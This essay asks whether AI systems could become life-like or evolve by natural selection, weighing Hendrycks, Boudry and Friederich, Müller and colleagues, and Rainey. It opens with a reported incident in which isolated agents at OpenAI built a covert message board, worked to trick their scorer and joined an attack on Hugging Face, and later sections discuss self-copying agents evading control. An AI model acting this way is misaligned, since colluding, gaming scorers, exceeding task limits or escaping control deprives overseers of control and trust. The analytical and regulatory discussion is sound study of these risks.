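In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It launched tens of thousands of agents, each working alone on its own task. Investigators from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, later spent six days at OpenAI with a colleague from Redwood Research, another research group. They had access to about 1,300 records of what individual agents had done. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes their findings.

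Some of the tasks were impossible by mistake. One agent with such a task found that it could leave messages where other agents would see them, and asked for help. Within a few hours, more than 50 agents were using this message board. Over the next few days, about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them later joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

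METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick it into passing them, and that stealing the answers was a lesser motive. Within hours, the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers, but in their written reasoning they assumed the scorer would also check how they had got them. OpenAI had never set up that check, so the agents could have got full marks by handing in the answers.

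In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, a summary of the same findings, Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes that the agents targeted the scorer and only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans. They recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined because it might help the group and because of what METR calls a general inclination to help their "peers".

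The swarm was surprisingly well organised. One agent gave its notes to another with the same task and a bigger computing budget, and the second agent then handed out hundreds of assignments. During the attack, agents specialised in different parts of the work. They developed rules for who could change a shared file and how to veto a plan, although one agent gave the others only about 40 seconds to object.

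Useful habits spread among agents by imitation. On 9 July an agent created a personal mailbox, which nobody used. About five hours later another agent, apparently unaware of the first mailbox, had the same idea and told others how to use it. Some hours later, METR found an agent inspecting a mailbox and copying the design. By the end of 13 July, agents had sent more than 19,000 messages through mailboxes.

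Some agents risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. "Recruiters" looked for agents with little computing budget left and urged them to volunteer, and several volunteers crashed or ended their own runs. A general drive to survive does not easily explain this, although agents near the end of their budgets had little to lose. A shared goal of beating the scorer explains it better, because an agent could sometimes serve that goal by stopping.

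Nobody at OpenAI planned the message board, the division of labour or the attack, but the company launched the agents, gave many of them the same kind of impossible problem, and let some run for days. Most of the agents were also copies of the same model, which made it easier for them to understand one another.

Training may also have played a part. According to OpenAI, agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May. If agents that shared information scored better, training would have strengthened the habit. METR's investigation didn't cover how the behaviour arose, so we can't tell how much of the cooperation came from rewards, from human writing about teamwork, or from the situation itself.

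The swarm was also fragile. Early on 12 July a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators of the attack, stopped at the same moment. METR doesn't know why, but thinks something outside the swarm probably shut them down. An ant colony can replace lost workers because its queen lays more eggs, but this swarm gained members only when OpenAI launched more agents.

This kind of collective organisation is the best example of a life-like property in present AI systems that nobody designed. It is still a long way from being alive. People organise themselves in similar ways at work, and we don't usually consider the groups they form to be organisms.

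### What would the organism be?

If someone claimed that a new organism took part in the attack on Hugging Face, it would be unclear which thing they meant. OpenAI's unreleased model did most of the work, and another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for about 5% of the activity. The organism could be either of the two main sets of weights, any of the roughly 1,200 running copies, the whole swarm, or the company.

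Philosophers have asked a similar question about minds, namely what an AI "self" might be. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) lists six candidates: the weights, a single running instance, the collective of instances, a lineage of models, a character, or a model together with its tools and surroundings. Beckmann and Butlin examine several of these. The weights don't change during a conversation, and the same weights can produce very different behaviour in different conversations. A piece of hardware doesn't correspond to any one conversation either.

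Beckmann and Butlin therefore take seriously the idea that a mind could be what they call a virtual instance, which is the model as it runs in one conversation, whichever machines do the computing. One objection is that only the text so far connects the steps of a conversation. They reply that attention also carries forward information from the network's earlier internal states. In Llama 3 70B, a fairly small model by current standards, the computation at the 101st token draws on 8 × 80 × 100 = 64,000 connections to earlier states. They also consider identifying a mind with a persona, a stable character that the model adopts within one conversation or across many, but they don't claim to have settled the question.

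An organism has to keep itself going and, on many accounts, reproduce. A virtual instance does neither, so it may be a poor candidate for an organism even if it is a good candidate for a mind. It usually ends with the conversation, and what happened in the conversation doesn't change the model's weights. In July, the agent that took over its predecessor's work received a file of notes.

| Candidate | Who copies it? | What keeps it going? | Does it act to preserve itself? |
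|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Mostly people | Storage that people maintain | No, a file does nothing |
| Running copy | Usually nobody | A data centre and its staff | Sometimes, in tests |
| Agent swarm | Nobody | The same data centre and staff | It passed on notes and kept backups, but some members ended their own runs |
| Developing company | Nobody, though staff may leave to start another | Its staff and suppliers | Yes, through its staff |

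Biologists have trouble counting individuals too. A grove of aspens can be thousands of trunks growing from a single root system, and we can call it one organism or many. Either way, the tree or the grove feeds itself, repairs itself and puts up new shoots. With AI, such properties are split among different things. People copy the weights, the running copies sometimes resist shutdown, and the company pays for the electricity. An agent that could copy its own weights to a computer and pay to run them would combine more of these properties in one thing, although it would still need people to run the power station and make the chips.

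## Could AI systems come to evolve by natural selection?

The argument that artificial systems could become a new form of life needs some process that pushes them towards life-like properties, and natural selection is the best candidate. In 1970 the biologist Richard Lewontin set out three conditions for natural selection: variation, heredity and differences in the number of offspring. None of them requires genes or cells, so software can meet them. Reproduction alone is not enough. An agent that copied its own weights to a rented computer would be reproducing, but if all the copies were identical, none could outdo the others because of something it had inherited.

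Suppose 1% of the copies of an AI agent have a habit of storing backups of themselves on other computers, and that in each round they leave 5% more copies than the other agents do. The ratio of agents with the habit to agents without it then follows this rule:

ratio after n rounds = starting ratio × 1.05ⁿ

The ratio of agents with the habit to agents without it starts at 1 to 99, or 0.0101. After 100 rounds it is 0.0101 × 131.5 = 1.33, so about 57% of the agents have the habit, and this can happen without anyone wanting it or noticing.

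Now suppose the developers begin testing for the habit, and in every round they delete 10% of the agents that have it. The multiplier drops from 1.05 to 1.05 × 0.9 = 0.945, and after another 100 rounds only about 0.5% of agents have the habit. Even deleting 5% of them per round would make the habit decline slowly. But if one agent in a million has a version of the habit that the test never detects, that version keeps spreading, reaching 1.7% of the population after 200 rounds and 69% after 300.

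The result therefore depends on who or what determines which agents leave copies, and how much the people in charge can see. Most disagreement about AI evolution is about these two things.

### Does competition favour selfish AI?

Dan Hendrycks (2023) of the Center for AI Safety argues in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI development will meet Lewontin's conditions. Companies build many different agents, new versions keep much of the old ones, and the more useful agents spread further. He adds that natural selection tends to favour selfishness, so the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish.

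He uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps an agent spread, often at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends it. One of his examples is the lancet liver fluke, a parasite that makes an infected ant climb to the top of a blade of grass, where a grazing animal is likely to eat it. The fluke needs to get inside the animal, but it doesn't plan this. Flukes that happened to affect ants this way left more offspring.

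Hendrycks expects competition between companies to have a similar effect on AI. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught breaking it. The second agent can do everything the first can and sometimes more, so it will tend to earn more money. Other companies then have to imitate the rival or lose business. They can also save money by checking their agents' work less often, especially after a year in which nothing has gone wrong. He argues that a few conscientious developers can't prevent this, because less scrupulous agents will outcompete theirs.

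Hendrycks uses a broad definition of heredity. On his account, even a model trained from scratch inherits something if its developers reuse a successful design or data set. AI already evolves by this standard, but so does most technology. Web browsers are another of his examples. Each version builds on earlier ones, and Internet Explorer died out as people moved to its competitors. Browsers have evolved in this sense without developing any tendency to resist deletion.

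His idea of selfishness is broad too. He says that an AI that takes over a task and leaves someone without a job is often behaving selfishly. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates his argument, also calls AIs selfish if they help people develop more intelligent but less interpretable AIs. A combine harvester would be selfish in much the same way, since farmers bought more harvesters as the machines replaced farm workers. We can't infer that an AI would lie to people or fight to keep itself running just because it is selfish in this sense.

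The example of the two companies is more convincing because it describes how a harmful trait could spread. But it assumes that breaking the law is profitable. If courts impose large fines or customers leave, the law-abiding agent may do better.

### Domestication

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI can meet Lewontin's conditions, but they object that Hendrycks uses "natural selection" in two senses. He shows that AI development meets the minimal definition, then predicts selfishness from what happens in the wild, where nobody does the selecting. Dogs also meet the minimal definition, since they vary, puppies take after their parents, and some dogs have more puppies than others. But people have often killed aggressive dogs or stopped them from breeding, so many breeds have become gentle and obedient.

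Boudry and Friederich borrow a framework from the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, who treats evolution as more or less Darwinian along several dimensions. He calls the result a Darwinian space. Here is how some of the dimensions they discuss apply to three cases:

| | Wild bacteria | Dogs | Present AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source of new variants | Random mutation | Random mutation and mixing of parents' genes | Mostly deliberate changes by engineers |
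| Inheritance | Mostly from one parent cell, with some genes from neighbours | From two parents | Designs, data and code from many sources |
| Size of changes | Mostly small | Mostly small | Small adjustments and complete redesigns |
| Who selects | Nobody | Mostly breeders | Developers, customers and regulators |

The last row matters most for their argument. A population is domesticated, in their sense, if people control its reproduction. House cats are only partly domesticated because most of them choose their own mates. Domesticated AI systems could still be dangerous because of what their breeders want. An army, for example, could breed them for killing, just as people have bred dogs for fighting.

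They also doubt that market competition necessarily makes a technology more dangerous. Airlines compete fiercely, yet flying has become much safer, partly because passengers care about safety and partly because of regulation. Security failures can help ruin an airline, as they did Pan Am after the Lockerbie bombing of 1988. They acknowledge that the comparison with AI is imperfect. Engineers know the main ways an aircraft can fail, but AI has so many uses that nobody can list all the ways it might cause harm. Airline passengers also bear much of the risk of flying, whereas an AI system may harm people who never chose to use it.

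Charles Darwin described a case between deliberate breeding and wild evolution, which he called unconscious selection. People keep the animals they like best and change the breed without meaning to. Something similar could happen with chatbots. If users are 5% more likely to keep a chatbot that flatters them, their choices will spread flattery as quickly as the backup habit spread, even if no developer or user wants chatbots to be dishonest. Boudry himself describes current AI systems as sycophantic.

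Unconscious selection doesn't usually favour an urge to survive, though. A chatbot that flatters its users may spread, but one that prevents them from closing it probably won't.

### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry published *Evolvable AI* in PNAS. Müller studies the evolution of viruses, Steels is an AI researcher, and Szathmáry is an evolutionary biologist. They define evolvable AI as systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of use can undergo Darwinian evolution. In a breeder scenario, people decide what counts as success and control reproduction, while in an ecosystem scenario, variants spread through their own success in an open environment.

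The Brighter Side's *Evolvable AI could push technology into a new phase of evolution* gives examples of breeding that are already in use, such as EvoPrompt and Promptbreeder, which evolve the instructions that people give to language models. Such a program starts with a set of prompts, scores each on some task, makes altered versions of the successful ones and repeats the process. Another system, AutoML-Zero, started with basic mathematical operations and evolved short programs that rediscovered some central ideas in machine learning.

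Their main evidence about ecosystems comes from digital evolution systems such as Tierra, in which parasites appeared without anyone selecting for them. They argue that some recent AI research is moving closer to this. Their most striking example is the Darwin Gödel Machine, which chooses a coding agent from an archive, has a language model write a new version, and tests what the new version can do. Because the agents themselves write code, an improved agent may also be better at producing further improvements.

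In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, Boudry replies that people still do the selecting. The agents' chances of reproducing depend largely on their scores on two sets of programming problems that the researchers chose, and no agent copies itself outside the experiment. He is right that this makes the Darwin Gödel Machine a breeder scenario, although people now make fewer of the decisions in each round.

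### How AI could evolve faster than organisms

Müller and colleagues warn that AI has several ways to evolve faster than organisms do. The first is that AI systems can inherit what an individual has learned. A copy of a fine-tuned model inherits the changes from fine-tuning, whereas a blacksmith's children don't inherit the muscles that come from hammering. Developers often store these changes in an adapter, a small file of extra numbers that modifies how the model behaves. They can attach the same one to any number of copies.

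Developers can also merge models. Suppose a weight is 0.54 in one version of a model, fine-tuned for coding, and 0.48 in another, fine-tuned for translation. The simplest merge averages every weight, so this one becomes 0.51. The merged model may have some of both skills, though it can also be worse than either original.

Finally, an AI system that writes software can take working code from the internet instead of inventing every useful part itself, much as a bacterium can pick up a gene for antibiotic resistance from another species. Müller and colleagues also compare this to cancer, which exploits developmental programs already present in the body.

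An equation published by George Price in 1970 shows why these shortcuts matter:

change in the average trait = effect of selection + average change between parent and offspring

Suppose a group of agents averages 10 on a test of deception. The more deceptive agents leave more copies, so if we count each agent once for every copy it leaves, the average is 11. Selection has raised the average by 1. Developers then retrain all the copies, which lowers each one's score by 2. The new average is 10 + 1 − 2 = 9.

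In organisms, mutations are mostly small and have no aim, so over many generations the useful changes come from selection. In AI, the equivalent changes can be large and deliberate. While developers control these changes, they can use them to undo the effects of selection. If agents rewrote their own code, the changes could also speed up the spread of traits that help them copy themselves.

Boudry and Friederich think intelligent AI systems would be less Darwinian, because they would plan their own evolution instead of leaving it to blind selection. But selection would continue if many agents had different plans for their successors and the successors inherited those plans, because the plans that produced the most copies would become the most common.

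### Can people keep control of reproduction?

Müller and colleagues also think the comparison with domestic animals is too comforting. Farmers breed cows for milk and maize for bigger cobs, which doesn't help either escape human control, but developers select AI systems for intelligence, which might help them escape. Boudry answers that chess programs have become far better at chess than any human without becoming harder to control.

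But as agents become more useful, they also get better at most of the skills needed to copy themselves, whereas a chess program improves only at chess. AI systems will therefore probably become better able to escape, though Boudry's reply is more convincing about whether they will tend to do so.

Müller and colleagues also argue that any imperfect attempt to control reproduction will select for whatever evades it. For example, the hidden version of the backup habit survived the developers' test, which removed its competitors. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, from the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, therefore calls for central human control over AI reproduction that is "absolute and complete". The specific proposals are to require human approval before a system can deploy or host itself, track where adapters and merged models come from, and test routinely for deception.

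Complete control would be hard to achieve because people have already downloaded many open models. Müller and colleagues think AI development looks more like an ecosystem than a farm because so many people are copying and modifying these models. Boudry instead compares it to the history of crops and dogs, which countless people bred without a central plan. He argues that AI systems are less likely to converge on a single selfish type if the people selecting them want different things. His comparison works as long as people decide what to copy, but it no longer applies if even one of them releases an agent that copies itself.

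Boudry thinks such a release is likely eventually, either by accident or deliberately. He calls such AI "feral", the word for domestic animals that have come to breed without human control. He agrees that feral AI would be very hard to eliminate, but he expects a long arms race instead of a catastrophe. Computer viruses have existed for decades, and security companies have generally caught up with new ones before they could infect every computer. He also notes that parasites rarely drive their hosts to extinction.

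A reader of his essay adds that feral dogs still wag their tails and are more likely to lick people than bite them. Feral AI might similarly keep much of the behavior it learned in training. This is plausible for the first generations, but helpful habits would gradually disappear if agents without them left more copies.

Müller and colleagues instead compare feral AI to cyanobacteria, which evolved photosynthesis and filled the air with oxygen, poisoning much of the life that existed then. Cyanobacteria weren't parasites and didn't need the organisms they killed. Feral AI would at first be in a weaker position, because it would depend on people for electricity and new chips. It could still do a great deal of damage, and would become more dangerous if it could maintain its own machines.

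### The exchange in PNAS

Boudry also sent a letter to PNAS, agreeing that uncontrolled evolution would be a serious threat but saying that Müller and colleagues had overstated how close it was. They replied on 2 July 2026. Four of the disagreements help show which claims each side can support.

Müller and colleagues argue that even breeding can go wrong, because people will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, which makes rare but catastrophic failures easy to miss. Boudry and Friederich had already pointed out that traditional plant breeders also judged by outward traits, knowing nothing about DNA, and occasionally produced a poisonous potato variety. A poisonous potato harms a limited number of people, so it is reasonable to worry more about AI. But a rare failure isn't an evolved trait unless it helps the system leave copies. Tests of outward behaviour could select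 for such failures if they reward systems for behaving well only during tests, as happened with digital organisms in Avida.

As evidence that the ecosystem scenario is near, the reply cites experiments in which models copied themselves to other computers. Müller and colleagues accept that evolution didn't produce this ability, but say the ability makes a transition to uncontrolled evolution possible. For that transition to happen, the copies would also have to survive, pass on differences and compete over many generations. Neither side cites a population of AI agents that has done this outside an experiment. The reply also appeals to the shared "intuition" of several experts, which is weak evidence about timing.

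Müller and colleagues quote the Rio Declaration of 1992, under which a lack of full scientific certainty is no excuse for postponing cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. They go further and argue that when the possible outcomes include the collapse of society, the only acceptable course is to plan for the worst that experts consider possible. The declaration doesn't require this, and its mention of cost-effectiveness allows measures to be weighed against each other. The two sides disagree less in practice than they seem to, because Boudry also thinks that self-replicating AI agents should probably be banned.

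Müller and colleagues' original paper warned that AI could be close to a "Wuhan moment", meaning an event like the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Boudry objected that the ancestors of that virus had spent hundreds of millions of years evolving to infect animals, while people have bred AI throughout its history. In their reply, Müller and colleagues accept that the virus had evolved in the wild and that AI may be at an early stage. They say they meant that scientists already knew how such a virus could reach humans and that stricter rules could have made this less likely. On this reading, the comparison is a good argument for preparing early, but it is not evidence of how soon the event might come.

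### What could regulators measure?

Regulators can't act on the difference between breeding and an ecosystem unless they can tell when a system is moving from one to the other. Rana and Singh (2026), in *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter published in PNAS eight days after the reply, propose checking each system for five things:

- whether it can start new copies of itself
- whether its prompts, memories, tools, code or weights persist from one copy to the next
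- whether it has ways of changing them
- whether something in its surroundings rewards some versions over others
- whether it has access to browsers, cloud computers, robots or other means of acting on the world

They want developers to record the descent of every part that a system can pass on, including its memories and tools. These records would reveal habits that spread without anyone copying the model, such as the mailboxes that OpenAI's agents imitated in July. They also suggest firm limits, such as forbidding agents to rent cloud computers on their own or deploy themselves without supervision.

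The first item is the easiest to express as a number. Epidemiologists describe the spread of a disease by its reproduction number, the average number of people that each infected person goes on to infect. For AI, the equivalent would be the average number of working copies that each copy makes before someone removes it:

reproduction number = attempts per copy × chance that an attempt succeeds

Suppose each attempt by an AI agent to copy itself has a 13% chance of success. If each copy can make five attempts, the reproduction number is 0.65, and a population of 100 shrinks to about one after ten generations. With ten attempts, the reproduction number is 1.3, and the same population grows to almost 1,400. The agent is equally capable in both cases, but in the second it has more time before anyone stops it. A regulator would therefore need to measure how quickly people detect and remove copies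 as well as what the agent can do.

Records of descent would also allow researchers to estimate how quickly a trait responds to selection. Animal breeders use this formula:

change per generation = heritability × (average of the parents − average of the whole population)

Suppose agents take an average of 10 unauthorised actions per 1,000 tasks, and the ones that leave copies average 14. If the heritability is 0.5, the next generation will average 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 12. If the trait isn't inherited at all, or the agents that leave copies are no different from the others, the average will stay at 10.

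Selection in an open environment is much harder to measure in advance. Researchers can observe which agents do well in a closed test, but other traits may help outside it. They can measure the reproduction number of agents loose on the internet only after those agents have escaped. Developers who follow the rules can record which agents descend from which, but someone who downloads open weights and removes the safeguards probably won't. Limits on what agents may do are therefore more useful than a single score for evolvability, though they need enforcement too.

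### People and AI as one individual

Natural selection might also act on people and AI together. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), the biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg argue that the two could become such an individual as each grows more dependent on the other. An evolutionary individual is a unit that reproduces as a whole, so selection can act on it as a whole.

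Their model is the origin of complex cells. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* describes these cells as most likely arising when a bacterium joined with an archaeon, another kind of single-celled microbe. Both ancestors could live and reproduce on their own, but the bacterium's descendants, the mitochondria that supply most of the energy in our cells, no longer can. When a cell divides, both new cells receive some of its mitochondria. A mitochondrion that multiplied at the expense of its cell could gain briefly, but its line would end if the cell died, so selection acts on the partnership.

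Biologists call such events major evolutionary transitions, though the term has two meanings. Szathmáry and John Maynard Smith introduced it in 1995 mainly for changes in how life stores and passes on information. Their list included human language, which didn't turn separate organisms into a larger one. Many biologists now reserve the term for the appearance of new kinds of individuals. Evolvable AI could be a major transition in the older sense even if it isn't one in the newer sense.

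Dependence alone does not create a new individual. People depend on their gut bacteria, but they pick up many of them from food and from other people, so a child's bacteria may not come mainly from its parents. In *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, Rainey considers how people and AI could acquire joint heredity. If the contents of parents' AI devices were copied to their children's devices, children would inherit a combination of genes and AI.

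Suppose half of all families use one AI assistant and average 2.2 children, while the other half use another and average 2.0. About 52.4% of the children then grow up with the first assistant. If all the children keep their assistants as adults, the first assistant's share of families rises from 50% to 52.4%. If they instead choose between the two at random, the share returns to 50%, and the difference in family size has no lasting effect on which assistant people use.

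Biologists usually distinguish two routes to a new individual, and Rainey has proposed a third:

- **Fraternal.** Similar units stay together and begin to reproduce as a group, as cells did in the first animals. People and AI are too different for this, but copies of the same model could do it. A swarm of agents would have to give rise to new swarms that resembled it, which the July swarm did not do.
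- **Egalitarian.** Different kinds of organism join, as in the complex cell, and their reproduction becomes tied together. An AI would first have to reproduce independently. This makes it an unlikely route for present systems.
- **Autogenic.** A lineage produces a new component itself, and the component becomes a reliable part of what parents pass on to their offspring. AI fits this description best, because it starts as a human product and never needs to have lived independently.

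All three can lead to reproduction of the whole, but only if offspring reliably receive all its parts. At present, children get their AI from companies, which replace their models many times in a human generation. A family's stored data and habits of use could outlast any particular model, but selection could act on them only if they affected how many children people have. *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, from the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology, describes the whole idea as speculative.

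In Rainey and Hochberg's model, a merger would also involve a loss of independence, just as mitochondria lost the ability to live alone. According to a press release from the German science news service Informationsdienst Wissenschaft, the outcome for people will depend more on societies, governments and institutions than on the technology.

### Would evolving make AI alive?

AI already evolves in the minimal sense, but this doesn't make it alive unless we also count web browsers as alive. Evolution without a human selector would be a much better reason to call it alive. A population of agents that copied themselves with variations and competed for computers would meet Joyce's definition of life as well as digital organisms do, if we ignore the word "chemical". Such a population could arise without anyone designing it, for example if an agent escaped from a test and its copies began to vary.

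Such agents would still rely on machines that people build and repair. Müller and colleagues suggest the name "Life 2.0" for what evolvable AI might become, but The Brighter Side reports that they consider two thresholds unmet, because present AI doesn't maintain itself and restrictions on how people deploy it still limit open-ended evolution. *Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* is stricter, requiring computers to replicate themselves completely without human help and keep getting better at it. If that includes the hardware, an AI population would need its own chip factories. Without them, people would dispute whether it was alive, as they do with viruses.

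A human and an AI combined into one individual could be a new form of life even though the human was already alive, just as the complex cell was a new form of life even though both its ancestors were already alive. But the human would supply the metabolism, the self-repair and the ability to have children, so we could call the combination a new form of life and still have no reason to call the AI part alive.
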